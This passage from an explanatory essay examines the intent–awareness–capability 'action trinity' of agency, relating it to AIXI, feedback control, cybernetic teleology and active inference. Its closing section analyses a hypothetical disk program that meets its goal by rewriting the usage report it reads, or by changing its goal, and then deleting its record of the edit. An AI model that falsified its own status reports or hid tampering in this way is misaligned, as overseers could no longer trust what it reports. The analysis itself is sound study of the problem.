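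The 2018 definition of capability is slightly too broad. Abbass and colleagues define it as anything that changes the agent's awareness, without the earlier reference to a capacity to do so. Taken literally, this excludes a tool that the agent has but isn't using, and includes a stranger who fills the disk with videos. They clearly mean something the agent can choose to use, because they go on to explain how the agent chooses between capabilities. The distinction between elements, options and actions, which they unfortunately dropped, makes that explicit.

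### Mutual tension and the priority of intent

Lambert and Scholz wrote that the trinity is founded on "mutual tension", meaning that the three parts limit one another. If awareness falls while capability stays the same, the agent can achieve less of what it intends. For example, a program with permission to delete files might be able to free a fifth of a disk if it knows which files are duplicates, but it cannot safely delete anything if it does not know. It can also achieve less if it knows about the duplicates but loses permission to delete them. If it must free the space without knowing which files are duplicates, it needs some other capability, such as a spare disk.

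Military operations in Mussoria, a fictional island nation, illustrate the effect of poor awareness. Flying a transport aircraft there is predictable enough for standard procedures. Special forces landing during civil unrest have to probe the situation and adapt, because nobody can predict what they will meet. A commander's intent has to suit the uncertainty, because the units may coordinate on the wrong thing if it is too narrow and will act together only by coincidence if it is too broad.

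More information does not always give an agent more awareness. Lambert and Scholz described experiments at the University of Melbourne in which command teams that received more detailed information could become overloaded without realising it, and performed worse. This is consistent with the idea of mutual tension, because awareness is what an agent makes of the information. Adding sensors or data will therefore not necessarily increase what an agent can achieve.

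Lambert and Scholz described intent as driven by an underlying will and called it "in some sense the foremost of the trinity", and Abbass and colleagues repeated this. One reason is that awareness and capability are of little use to an agent with no purpose. Lambert and Scholz pointed out that neither superior information nor superior firepower ensures that a military mission succeeds.

Another reason, which neither version states, is that an agent free to choose its intent could change it to match what it already expected, instead of choosing capabilities to bring its awareness closer to its intent. A program whose disk was 80 percent full could make 80 percent its intended level. Some adjustment is reasonable, and Lambert and Scholz wanted agents to adapt their intent to the capability they knew was available. The 2018 chapter similarly summarises the account as "an agent seeks achievable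 intent". But something has to keep the agent from giving up its goals whenever they become inconvenient. The chapter assigns that role to a will "to seek utility, survival or other motivation", without explaining how a program comes to have one.

### Choosing a course of action

Lambert and Scholz stated their rule for choosing between courses of action as a formula. Let I(t, k) be the state that the agent, at the present time t, intends for a later time k. Let A(k) be the awareness it expects to have at time k if it follows a particular sequence of capability options. The agent should choose the sequence that minimises the sum

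Σₖ difference(I(t, k), A(k)),

which adds up the gaps at all the times for which it intends something.

The diagram has eight options and two times for which the agent intends something. In the best course of action, the agent uses one option before the first time and two more before the second. The sum excludes the state between those last two options because the agent intends nothing in particular for that moment. The gap may therefore grow for a while without counting against the plan. For instance, compression software may need temporary space, which makes a disk fuller before the compression frees space.

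Suppose a program finds a disk 80 percent full and intends it to be 60 percent full after one hour and 50 percent after two. It can begin by compressing files, which should bring the disk to 65 percent. It can then either wait or move old files to an archive, which would leave the disk 50 percent full. Or it can begin by deleting a large search index, which would bring the disk to 62 percent. But the archiving tool uses the index to find old files, so the program could then only wait.

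| First hour | Second hour | Gap after one hour | Gap after two hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compress: 65% | Archive: 50% | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Compress: 65% | Wait: 65% | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Delete the index: 62% | Wait: 62% | 2 | 12 | 14 |

A program that looked only one hour ahead would delete the index, because that leaves a gap of 2, while compressing leaves a gap of 5. The full rule selects compressing and then archiving. The 2018 wording fits either choice, because Abbass and colleagues say that the agent chooses capabilities to reduce the error, and both first steps reduce it from its initial 20 points. They also say that intent establishes future goals, so they may have had the longer calculation in mind, but the chapter does not describe it.

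Lambert and Scholz noted that one could treat the choice as a dynamic programming problem. Dynamic programming solves a problem with several stages by starting from the last. Let V(s) be the smallest total gap that the agent can still achieve from situation s onwards, not counting the gap in s itself. Then

V(s) = the minimum, over the available options, of [gap in s′ + V(s′)],

where s′ is the situation that the option should produce. After compressing, the best the program can do is archive, which adds nothing to the total, so V = 0. After deleting the index it can only wait, so V = 12. Back at the start, compressing costs 5 + 0 = 5 and deleting costs 2 + 12 = 14.

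The situation has to include everything that affects later options. If the program recorded only that the disk was 62 percent full, and not that the index was gone, its record would wrongly imply that it could still archive. For this practical reason, an agent's awareness should cover more than the quantities mentioned in its intent.

Working backwards saves no effort in such a small example, but it helps when many sequences lead to the same situation. Four options an hour for ten hours give more than a million sequences, but if only 100 different situations can arise, the program needs at most 4,000 calculations.

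Lambert and Scholz did not define "difference" in their formula, so the designer has to decide how to measure it. Percentage points work well for a single quantity, but an agent that must both free space and keep its backups recent needs a way to weigh one against the other. The formula also leaves out any harm that the intent doesn't mention, so if the intent mentions only disk space, deleting somebody's photographs scores as well as archiving them.

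The best plan can also change after the agent has started on it. Suppose the program compresses the files and then finds that the archive server is down. Waiting would leave the disk 65 percent full, but deleting the index would free 18 points and bring it to 47 percent, 3 points from the target. Deleting the index was not worth doing while archiving was possible, but it is now the best option. The intent may change too, which is why it has a t as well as a k in the formula. Lambert and Scholz criticised the Australian Defence Force's planning process partly for ignoring such changes. Under that process, a commander settled on a plan and then carried it out, by which time the situation might be different.

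### AIXI and the trinity

Abbass and colleagues first applied the trinity to AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, which Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter describe in the volume that Abbass and colleagues edited. AIXI takes an action, receives a percept, takes another action, and so on. Each percept consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of

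r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the first reward, r₂ the second, and so on, and the discount γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

An agent that knows its environment can find the best actions by planning ahead. The Bellman equations solve this problem, according to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), and the equation for V(s) above is a simple example. AIXI starts without any knowledge of its environment. It considers every computer program that could be producing its percepts and gives each a starting weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight. It discards programs that fail to reproduce the percepts received so far and plans with a weighted average of the rest. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), no agent can expect more reward on average over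 all computable environments with these weights, although another agent may do better in a particular environment. AIXI is uncomputable, so no computer can run it exactly.

In the mapping by Abbass and colleagues, AIXI's actions on its environment correspond to capability and the environment's actions on AIXI correspond to awareness. The reward measures how far AIXI has achieved its intent, and its will is to maximise reward. To restate the disk example in these terms, let the reward after each hour be 1 minus the gap, with the gap written as a fraction. Compressing and archiving then earns 0.95 and 1.00, while deleting the index and waiting earns 0.98 and 0.88. Compressing and archiving gives the higher total if the discount γ is above 0.25, and deleting the index and waiting does if γ is below 0.25. The second case is a small example of Everitt and Hutter's warning that too low a discount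 makes an agent "myopic", so that it gives up large future rewards for small immediate gains. The formula of 2005 has no discount and counts a gap after two hours as heavily as a gap after one.

Awareness fits AIXI less well. In the trinity, awareness is what the agent takes the state of the world to be, whereas a percept is only the latest evidence. The weights on the remaining programs match better because they represent what AIXI has concluded from all its percepts. Intent also fits awkwardly. A reward measures how well AIXI is doing but doesn't describe a state that AIXI should bring about, so AIXI has nothing to compare its awareness with.

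Everitt and Hutter also describe MC-AIXI-CTW, an approximation of AIXI that runs on an ordinary desktop computer. It learned to play Pac-Man and other games without being told the rules. In Pac-Man, its developers gave it only 16 bits of information at each step instead of the whole screen, such as the directions of the ghosts and whether food was near, which made the task easier to compute. As with the overloaded command teams, an agent with limited processing power did better with less information.

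### Goal reasoning and social planning

An agent that uses goal reasoning can reconsider its goals as well as its plans. Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, compares this to the United States, which pursued peace with the Axis powers until the events of 7 December 1941 and then changed its objective. Abbass and colleagues map goals onto intent and say that a difference between goals and awareness drives an agent's behaviour. They add that people may find an agent's goals easier to understand than its behaviour, which can be complex.

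They also connect goal reasoning with command. A person expresses an intent to a machine, and the machine responds with a capability, such as a plan. The person can then supervise more machines than if each one needed step-by-step control. This is close to the original use of the trinity, since Lambert and Scholz defined command as expressing intent to another, and control as expressing a plan and then monitoring and correcting its execution.

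Some goal-reasoning agents depend on a gap that the trinity leaves out, between what the agent expects and what it observes. *Self Monitoring Goal Driven Autonomy Agents* (2016) describes agents that revise their goals by reasoning about these discrepancies, which arise from the agent's own expectations. Suppose the disk program compresses files, expects the disk to be 65 percent full and finds it 78 percent full. The disk is 18 points above the intended 60 percent, which is a reason to free more space. It is also 13 points above what the program expected, which suggests that another program is filling the disk, and a good response might be to adopt the new goal of finding that program. A discrepancy can arise even when the target is met. If the disk is unexpectedly at exactly 60 percent, the program may still need to find out whether somebody has deleted something important. The 2005 rule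 uses expected awareness to compare plans, but neither version of the trinity has the agent compare its expectations with what it later observes.

Social planning, which Tim Miller, Adrian Pearce and Liz Sonenberg cover in another chapter, requires an agent to model the people it deals with. Abbass and colleagues apply the trinity to those people. A person's goals are intent, their beliefs are awareness, and their intentions, in effect their plans, are capability. The planning agent treats what others may do as possible outcomes of its own action. For example, the disk program may know that a user relies on the search index and could rebuild it. Two hours after the program deletes the index, the disk could then be 62 percent full, or back at 80 percent if the user has rebuilt it.

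| Model | Intent | Capability | Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Measured by reward | Actions on the environment | The environment's actions on the agent |
| Goal reasoning | Goals | Actions, or a plan offered in reply | What the agent compares with its goals |
| Social planning | A person's goals | A person's intentions or plans | A person's beliefs |
| Games | The goal of the game | The rules, which limit action | Feedback |

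The row on games comes from a chapter by Michael Barlow, who also lists voluntary participation as a defining trait of games. That trait does not correspond to intent, capability or awareness.

The terms change meaning from row to row. Capability can be a single action, a whole plan or the limits that rules place on a player, and awareness can be raw input or a settled belief. The table is useful for seeing roughly what each model is about, and Abbass and colleagues did not claim much more. But it does not show that these models are versions of one theory. A result about AIXI, for instance, does not apply to social planning just because both have something called awareness.

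### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The trinity resembles the belief-desire-intention model, which many researchers use to design agents. In that model, beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, desires are states it would like to bring about, and intentions are what it has committed to doing, usually with a plan. Awareness corresponds closely to belief, but "intent" and "intention" are easy to confuse. In the mapping for social planning, goals come under intent, but intentions come under capability because they are in effect plans.

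Lambert's agent ATTITUDE belongs to the same family. Lambert and Scholz listed beliefs, expectations, desires and intentions among its components, and drew its "mind" as separate parts for awareness, volition, action and interaction. The trinity may have begun as a simplified account of a program Lambert had already built, since they traced it to the paper that described ATTITUDE.

The simplification makes capability more prominent. The belief-desire-intention model has no separate term for what an agent can do, although a designer has to provide for it somewhere, usually in a library of plans. In the trinity, capability is one of the three parts, so it is easy to describe an agent that has good information and a clear goal but cannot act.

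The trinity lacks commitment. Under the 2005 rule, the best course of action is whatever minimises the total gap at the moment, so the agent has no reason to keep its earlier choice if a slightly better one appears. An agent with intentions keeps to its plan until it has a good reason to reconsider, which saves computation and makes the agent easier for others to work with. For example, if the disk program tells a user that it will archive old files at three o'clock, the user can prepare only if the program won't change plans at five to three to bring the disk one percentage point closer to its target.

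## Choosing actions by the gap between goal and perception

Abbass and colleagues wrote that the gap between an agent's awareness and its intent "drives capability choice". This might mean only that the agent's actions tend to reduce the gap, which an observer could establish by watching. Or it might mean that the agent measures the gap and that the measurement causes the action. For example, a heater on a timer set for ordinary weather and a heater with a thermostat can both keep a room near 20 degrees on an ordinary day. If somebody opens a window, the thermostat keeps the heating on for longer because it responds to the gap, while the timer switches it off at the usual hour.

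If the claim is about causes, it explains how a system can reach the same result by different actions, in conditions nobody foresaw. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, follows earlier philosophers in dividing this ability into plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic if it can reach an outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and persistent if it corrects for disturbances along the way. A hunting falcon is both, because it can reach its prey from anywhere in a field and changes course when the prey moves.

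### A feedback loop step by step

Gary Cziko's book *The Things We Do* (2000) uses a car's cruise control as an example. The driver has set it to 65 miles an hour, and the car is doing 70.

1. A sensor measures the speed, 70.
2. The controller subtracts this from the set speed, which gives an error of −5.
3. Because the error is negative, the controller reduces the throttle.
4. The car slows down, by an amount that also depends on the slope and the wind.
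5. The sensor measures the new speed, and the cycle begins again.

The controller works without information about the slope, the wind or the number of passengers, because all of these affect the one quantity it measures. Engineers call this negative feedback because the response opposes the error. Positive feedback reinforces a change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl.

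The strength of the response matters as well as its direction. Suppose that each second the controller changes the car's speed by a fraction g of the error e. The error that remains is

e′ = (1 − g)e.

Suppose a controller starts with an error of 5 and at each step makes a correction equal to g times the current error. If g is 0.5, the error shrinks to 2.5 and then to 1.25. If g is 1.5, the controller overshoots, but the error still shrinks, from 5 to −2.5 to 1.25. If g is 2.5, the error goes from 5 to −7.5 to 11.25 and keeps growing. A system can therefore act in the right direction at every step and still widen the gap.

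Suppose the car reaches a hill that slows it by 2 miles an hour every second. With g at 0.5, the car settles at 61, because the controller only produces a correction of 2 when the error is 4. If the error were zero, it would make no correction for the hill. Real cruise controls avoid this lasting error by also adding up past errors, so their actions depend on more than the present gap.

Feedback devices are much older than the theory. The ancient Greek engineer Ktesibios needed a steady flow of water for a clock, but water runs faster from a full vessel than from a nearly empty one. He kept the water in the vessel at a constant level with a mechanism that *The Things We Do* compares to the one in a flush toilet.

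### Purpose as feedback

The idea that a feedback loop can have a purpose became influential through *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), a short paper by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper came out of Wiener and Bigelow's work on aiming anti-aircraft guns. They were trying to build a device that would predict where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

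Rosenblueth and colleagues classified behaviour by an object's observable inputs and outputs, without looking inside it. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, which they defined as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. Not every machine is purposeful by this definition. A clock moves in an orderly way but towards no final condition. A gun has no built-in purpose, since somebody can fire it at random, but a torpedo that seeks its target does.

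They then defined teleological behaviour as purposeful behaviour "controlled by the margin of error" between the object and its goal. Teleology had fallen into disrepute because it seemed to require a future event to cause an earlier one. Feedback does not require this, since the torpedo turns in response to signals it is receiving now. Ernst von Glasersfeld later made a similar point about people in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990). Someone who finds lost car keys, or gets down the stairs in a power cut, relies on past experience and not on anything in the future.

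Part of the paper's argument came from physiology. A person who lifts a glass of water chooses a purpose, not a sequence of muscle contractions. In patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, until the water spills. The swings resemble those of the cruise control with g at 2.5, and the paper suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control this kind of feedback. The suggestion rested only on that resemblance, but it showed that the theory could account for failures of purpose as well as successes.

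They also saw that the present gap is often the wrong one to act on. An amoeba follows whatever it is reacting to, but a cat runs to where the mouse will be. They called this first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower must also predict the stone's path.

A snake strikes so fast that nothing it sees during the strike can change its movement. Rosenblueth and colleagues still held that purposeful behaviour needs signals from the goal at some time, even if only before the strike. This requirement is a problem when the goal does not exist, because there is then nothing for the signals to come from.

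### Means-ends analysis and the control of perception

In the late 1950s Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw applied the idea of a gap to reasoning in their program, the General Problem Solver. Its method, means-ends analysis, compares the present situation with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks for an action that reduces differences of that kind. If something prevents the action, removing the obstacle becomes a new goal. Newell and Simon's everyday example is a parent who has to take a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce. But the car's battery is flat, so the parent needs a new one, and therefore a garage.

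A cruise control can describe the gap with a single number because it has only the throttle to adjust. That number would be little help to a program choosing among hundreds of actions. Means-ends analysis describes the gap as a set of differences, each of which suggests some actions and not others, but it gives less indication of progress. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, point out that classical planning programs typically check only whether the goal conditions hold, while control systems continuously measure their distance from the target.

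An agent that always reduces the difference between its situation and its goal can also reach a dead end. In a well-known puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Halfway through, two people have to come back, which increases the difference. The 2005 formula allows for detours like this because it counts the gap only at moments for which the agent intends something.

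William Powers applied feedback to the whole of psychology. Powers (1978) placed himself between B. F. Skinner, who thought outside forces give behaviour its apparent direction, and Abraham Maslow, who wrote of "metamotivations" in people whose basic needs are satisfied. According to a post on the Cambridge University Press blog, his main book, *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), treats purposeful behaviour as control of the perceived results of action. For example, a driver in a gusting wind keeps moving the steering wheel irregularly. The movements make little sense by themselves, but they keep the driver's view of the lane nearly constant.

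This suggests a way to find out what somebody is trying to do. In one of Powers's demonstrations, two people hold opposite ends of a pair of knotted rubber bands, and one tries to keep the knot over a mark. Whenever the other person pulls, the first pulls back just enough to keep the knot still. An observer who doesn't know the goal can guess what the first person is controlling, disturb it, and see whether the person cancels the disturbance. If the disturbance has its full effect, the guess was wrong.

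In *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, Yin similarly argues that organisms are collections of negative feedback systems that control what they perceive, and that they cannot be described as systems whose inputs simply cause their outputs. The driver's steering and view of the lane do depend on each other. But each step in the loop is still ordinary cause and effect, so the argument counts against treating the input as independent of the output, not against causal explanation in general.

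For Powers, the standard that perception has to match is a signal inside the organism. Rosenblueth and colleagues had located the goal outside the organism, in its relation to another object, but philosophers soon showed what was wrong with this account.

### The missing goal

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected to so much of the 1943 paper that Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, replied that there was little in it "to which he does not emphatically object". Some of his objections were small, such as that the paper's definition implies a motionless object exhibits behaviour if the things around it move. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify a machine's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes. He further objected that people and animals often pursue things that aren't there, a problem feedback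 theorists have never found easy.

Israel Scheffler developed this problem in *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959) with the example of a cat crouching in front of an empty mousehole. The cat is waiting for a mouse, but a mouse that does not exist cannot emit signals, and there is no margin of error between it and the cat. This is worse than ordinary failure, because a torpedo that misses a ship has at least received signals from the ship.

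To say that a cat is waiting for a mouse can't just mean that it would chase a mouse if one appeared. Scheffler pointed out that the cat would also go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, though it isn't waiting for cream. Tugby gives a case in which the cat is waiting for a mouse but wouldn't chase it. The moment a mouse appeared, the owner would offer the cat salmon, which it much prefers, and the cat would ignore the mouse.

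Adding "as long as nothing interferes" does not help much. A complete list of possible interferences would be endless, and if an interference is just anything that stops the cat from catching the mouse, the condition becomes trivial. Tugby compares this problem with attempts to define fragility or electrical liveness by what would happen in a test. A wire may be live even if a safety device would cut the current as soon as anything touched it. The long record of failure in both debates is good evidence against a satisfactory formula, though Tugby does not claim that nobody could ever find one.

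Putting the goal inside the agent removes the difficulty about signals. In the action trinity, the cat's intent is to have caught a mouse, and its awareness is of a quiet hole. The gap between them exists whether or not there is a mouse. The cat still needs signals, but they come from the hole and the floor around it. If the intent specifies a mouse, this also resolves the problem of the bowl of cream, because a cat that went for the cream would be changing its intent.

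As a result, an observer can no longer define purpose by inputs and outputs alone, as the 1943 paper did. Powers's test of disturbing things still provides useful evidence about an intent, but having an intent can't consist of passing that test.

### What makes an inner state an intent

Most of an agent's inner states are not intents. The philosopher Fred Adams suggested in 1979 that the position of a thermostat's dial represents its target. If somebody turns the dial to 21 in very cold weather and the heater is too weak to get the room above 15, the dial still sets the target at 21, even though the room never gets that warm.

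A thermostat's dial setting serves as its intent because the thermostat compares its temperature reading with the setting and heats the room when the reading is lower. The colour of the case does not affect which temperature the thermostat works towards. A reasonable test of whether an inner state is an intent is to change only that state and see whether the system then works towards a different outcome.

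The test also separates thermostats from things that merely come to rest. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* contrasts a woodpecker hunting for grubs, which has a goal, with a pendulum returning to rest, which does not. The pendulum returns to its lowest point from many starting positions, as reliably as any thermostat, but no part of it records that point or makes a comparison. Ernest Nagel proposed a related condition, that the parts of a goal-directed system must be able to vary independently. A thermostat's dial can be at 21 degrees whether the room is at 10 or 30, but the forces that return a pendulum to rest depend on its position.

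It is harder to say what an intent is directed at. If a thermostat's thermometer reads two degrees too high and the dial is set to 21, the room will settle at 19. One could say that the thermostat aims at a room temperature of 21 degrees and fails, or that it aims at a thermometer reading of 21 and succeeds. Powers's theory supports the second interpretation, though the householder who bought the thermostat would choose the first.

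The same doubt applies to the cat. If it compares what it sees with something like "small, furry and moving", it will pounce on a toy as readily as on a mouse, so the comparison alone does not make catching a mouse its intent. An inner state therefore answers Scheffler only as precisely as the agent can distinguish outcomes. More basically, Tugby doubts whether simple devices can literally have inner representations. A thermostat does not need them in any demanding sense, because the device only has to compare its readings with the dial, but then its goal contains nothing beyond that comparison.

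Some philosophers think a goal must be more than a state that plays a role in a mechanism. On Bedau's diagnosis of the pendulum, having a goal involves some outcome being good. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, describe goals as "transient attractors", temporary states that behaviour converges on, and connect them as means and ends to how the organism maintains itself. This explains why reaching a goal should matter to an organism, without requiring the organism to store a description of the goal. It also makes the goal harder to find, because no single part of the organism corresponds to the thermostat's dial. A goal in software is easier to find when a programmer has written the target as a number in a file, where anyone can read and change it.

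### Aiming at a target under uncertainty

Even an agent with a clear intent needs a way to compare that intent with an uncertain future. Under the 2005 formula, the agent minimises the difference between what it intends and the awareness it expects to have, but the formula doesn't include probabilities. If "expects" means the average of the possible outcomes, an agent following the formula can choose a terrible plan.

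Suppose a program is meant to keep a water tank 50 percent full. One plan uses a faulty valve and is equally likely to leave the tank empty or completely full. The average outcome is 50 percent, exactly on target, so the gap is zero. But the tank is certain to miss the target by 50 points whichever way the gamble turns out, so the expected gap is

½ × |50 − 0| + ½ × |50 − 100| = 50.

The expected gap is never smaller than the gap between the target and the average outcome, because averaging the outcomes first lets misses in opposite directions cancel out. Lambert and Scholz's formula therefore needs to specify that the agent calculates the gap for each possible outcome and then averages those gaps.

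That still doesn't specify the agent's attitude to risk. Suppose the program has two more plans. One uses a manual pump, which will certainly leave the tank 40 percent full. The other uses an automatic pump, which has a 90 percent chance of filling the tank to exactly 50 percent and a 10 percent chance of emptying it.

| Plan | Average outcome | Gap from average to target | Expected gap | Expected squared gap |
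|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty valve: 0 or 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Manual pump: 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Automatic pump: 50 or 0 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 250 |

The faulty valve is the best plan when judged by the gap from the average, the automatic pump when judged by the expected gap, and the manual pump when judged by the expected squared gap, which penalises large misses more heavily. Squaring the gap may be sensible if an empty tank would ruin an expensive boiler, but it isn't if a tank that is 40 percent full is as useless as an empty one. An instruction to "reduce the error" doesn't specify which rule to use, so the designer has to decide.

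### Active inference

Active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues developed, expresses both goals and predictions as probabilities. An agent's goals are the probabilities it prefers for its possible observations, and it chooses plans by comparing these with the probabilities it predicts. Rafiee and Sutton describe the aim as minimising expected surprise. The surprise of an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability, so an observation with a probability of one in eight has a surprise of 3 bits. An agent that treats a half-full tank as what it should observe will find an empty one surprising and act to avoid it.

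The quantity that the agent minimises is called the expected free energy. For a plan π it is

G(π) = D[q(o | π), p(o)] + E[H(o | s)].

The first term, the risk, measures the gap between the observations the agent predicts and those it prefers. Here q(o | π) is the probability of each observation o if the agent follows the plan π, and p(o) is the probability the agent prefers that observation to have. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q/p) over the predicted observations, which is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The second term, the ambiguity, measures how unpredictable the observations would be even if the agent knew the true state s of the world. For example, a plan that takes the agent into thick fog has high ambiguity.

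If the agent updates its beliefs correctly, the same quantity can be rearranged as

G(π) = E[−log p(o)] − information gain.

The agent then favors plans that lead to the observations it prefers and plans that teach it about the state of the world. In the disk example, where the disk was equally likely to be 70 or 90 percent full, checking it gives the agent one bit of information. The 2005 formula gives the check no value until the agent considers what it will do next, whereas active inference counts the information gained immediately.

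Suppose the tank program can see the level clearly, so there is no ambiguity, and its preferred odds are 90 percent for half full, 5 percent for empty and 5 percent for full. The faulty valve has a risk of 3.3 bits, while a plan that is certain to leave the tank half full has a risk of only 0.15 bits. Active inference therefore avoids the mistake of averaging first. But a plan with a 5 percent chance of emptying the tank and a 5 percent chance of flooding it matches the preferred odds exactly, so its risk is zero and it scores better than the plan that is certain to succeed. This happens because the agent learns something by seeing an uncertain result, which the rearranged formula counts as a benefit. The example shows that matching a set of odds is not quite the same as wanting an outcome, though a designer can make the effect very small by giving the preferred outcome nearly all of the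 probability.

Researchers also disagree about where the interest in information comes from. Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley argued in 2021 that expected free energy is not simply free energy extended into the future, and that the most natural extension discourages exploration. If they are right, reducing surprise does not by itself make an agent curious, and the curiosity in active inference depends on how expected free energy was defined.

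Rafiee and Sutton describe active inference as one attempt to make an agent's standards less dependent on outsiders, since the agent's evaluations arise from its own interaction with the environment. They add that no current method fully achieves this. In the tank example, a designer chose the preferred odds, just as a householder chooses a thermostat's setting.

### Targets and rewards

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, does not give the agent a target. A reward scores states without specifying one to reach, which is why AIXI fit the trinity awkwardly. Rafiee and Sutton distinguish reinforcement learning from control by the judgement each makes. A control system registers how close it is to the target now, while a reinforcement learner assesses whether its behaviour was good, given everything it led to. The lack of a target is a deeper difference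 than the difference in timing, because the 2005 formula also adds up gaps over a whole plan.

It is easy to turn a target into a reward by making the reward the negative of the gap. The best possible reward is then zero, and the agent earns it by staying on target. The reverse works if the reward has a known upper bound. If no step can earn more than R, the shortfall at each step is R − r, and over T steps

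total shortfall = TR − total reward.

Since TR is fixed, the plan with the highest reward has the smallest shortfall, and the same holds for expected values. AIXI's rewards, for example, never exceed 1, so one can describe AIXI as an agent that tries to close the gap between its rewards and 1. This description is correct but not very informative, because there may be no state of the world that would close the gap.

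Maximising reward is equivalent to minimising the shortfall only if the agent also cannot change the number of steps, T. Suppose an agent can earn 0.8 per step for up to ten steps, with an upper bound of 1 per step, and may stop after any step. Running all ten steps earns 8 and leaves a shortfall of 2, while stopping after one step earns 0.8 and leaves a shortfall of only 0.2. Stopping after one step therefore minimises the shortfall, even though continuing would earn more reward. The designer can restore the equivalence by counting each unused step as earning zero reward, which raises the shortfall for stopping after one step to 9.2.

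Some rewards have no upper bound. If a trading program's reward is its profit in dollars, there is no highest value from which to subtract the current profit, and so no gap to close. The designer could set a target of $1 million, but that would be a different goal. The program would then score a profit of $1.2 million as a miss of $200,000 or, if only shortfalls counted, as no better than $1 million. Active inference has a form of the same limit, because its preferred probabilities must add up to 1 and so cannot keep rising forever as profit grows.

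A definition of action that depends on a gap therefore fits open-ended goals badly. An agent can approximate such a goal by adopting a higher target each time it succeeds, but something other than the gap has to choose the next target. In a chapter of the volume that Abbass and colleagues edited, Ron Sun argues that agents in unpredictable environments need internal motives, because nobody can specify the criteria for controlling them in advance. In another chapter, Kathryn Merrick and colleagues argue that agents need motives such as curiosity to form their own open-ended goals.

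Targets and rewards also differ in when they let an agent stop. A program that has to deliver one file can stop once the file arrives. A thermostat at its set temperature does nothing for the moment but must keep measuring. For the trading program, more profit is always better, so it will stop only if a deadline or a cost of trading makes it stop.

Even a program with a finite task may not stop if it is uncertain whether it has succeeded. Suppose the program that delivered the file estimates a 1 percent chance that the file arrived damaged. Checking reduces the expected gap, and because no check is perfect, checking again reduces it further. If checks carry no penalty, the program always has a reason to make another. The usual remedy is to have it stop once the chance of failure is below a set tolerance, such as one in a thousand, or to add a small penalty for each check.

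Curiosity is difficult to express as a target because a curious agent cannot describe what it has not yet discovered. An agent that only wanted to avoid surprise could sit in a dark, silent room. If it were rewarded for surprise instead, it could watch television static forever, since it would never learn to predict the next pattern. The researchers whom Rafiee and Sutton cite on intrinsic motivation often reward progress in learning, so that the agent loses interest in what it already predicts well and what it can't learn to predict. Expected free energy gives a similar result because the ambiguity of the static cancels out its novelty.

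In a small, unchanging world, such an agent would eventually have nothing left to learn, and one could describe its curiosity as a gap between what it knows and all there is to know. But Rafiee and Sutton also discuss Khurram Javed and Sutton's "Big World Hypothesis" that the world is orders of magnitude larger than any agent in it. An agent in such a world would have to keep adapting and would never come close to closing that gap.

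## When perception and the world come apart

An agent that acts to reduce the difference between its goal and its perception can eliminate that difference without changing the world. Both definitions allow this, because Franklin and Graesser describe an agent's effects in terms of what it later senses, and Abbass and colleagues in terms of changes in its awareness.

### Three ways to close a gap

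An agent can close the gap between what it perceives and its goal by changing the world, its perception of the world, or the goal. The disk program described earlier finds a disk 80 percent full, and its goal is to bring the disk to 60 percent after one hour and 50 percent after two. Suppose it learns how full the disk is from a usage report that it also has permission to edit. It could compress and archive files as before, rewrite the report to read 60 percent and then 50 percent, or change its goal to 80 percent.

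| Plan | Disk after one and two hours | Report after one and two hours | Total gap if the goal concerns the report | Total gap if the goal concerns the disk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compress, then archive | 65%, 50% | 65%, 50% | 5 | 5 |
| Rewrite the report | 80%, 80% | 60%, 50% | 0 | 20 + 30 = 50 |
| Change the goal to 80% | 80%, 80% | 80%, 80% | 0 by the new goal, 50 by the old | 0 by the new goal, 50 by the old |

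Rewriting the report is 5 points better than the honest plan if the program's intent concerns the report. It is 45 points worse if the intent concerns the disk and the program predicts that editing a text file will leave the disk 80 percent full. Programs with these two intents can have the same sensors, commands and predictions about each command's effects, and differ only in what the target number refers to.

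Changing the goal scores best only if the program judges each plan by the goal it will have afterwards. The 2005 formula uses the agent's current intent, so settling for 80 percent leaves a gap of 50. The 2018 wording doesn't specify which intent to use.

The action trinity does not rule out rewriting the report. Awareness is what the agent takes the state of the world to be, so a program with a record of editing the report has no reason to trust it. But the 2005 formula compares intent with the awareness the agent expects to have later, and the program could rewrite the report and then delete its record of having done so. Two hours later it would read 50 percent and wrongly accept that figure as true. Since the program can predict this in advance, the expected gap between intent and awareness is zero.

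To block this plan, the program has to score its current prediction about the disk rather than its prediction of what it will later believe. If the program doesn't tamper, the two agree on average. When the disk was equally likely to be 70 or 90 percent full, the program's average estimate was 80 percent before it checked, and its possible estimates after checking also averaged 80. If the program can predict that an action will shift its estimate in a particular direction without a matching change in the disk, the action is probably tampering.

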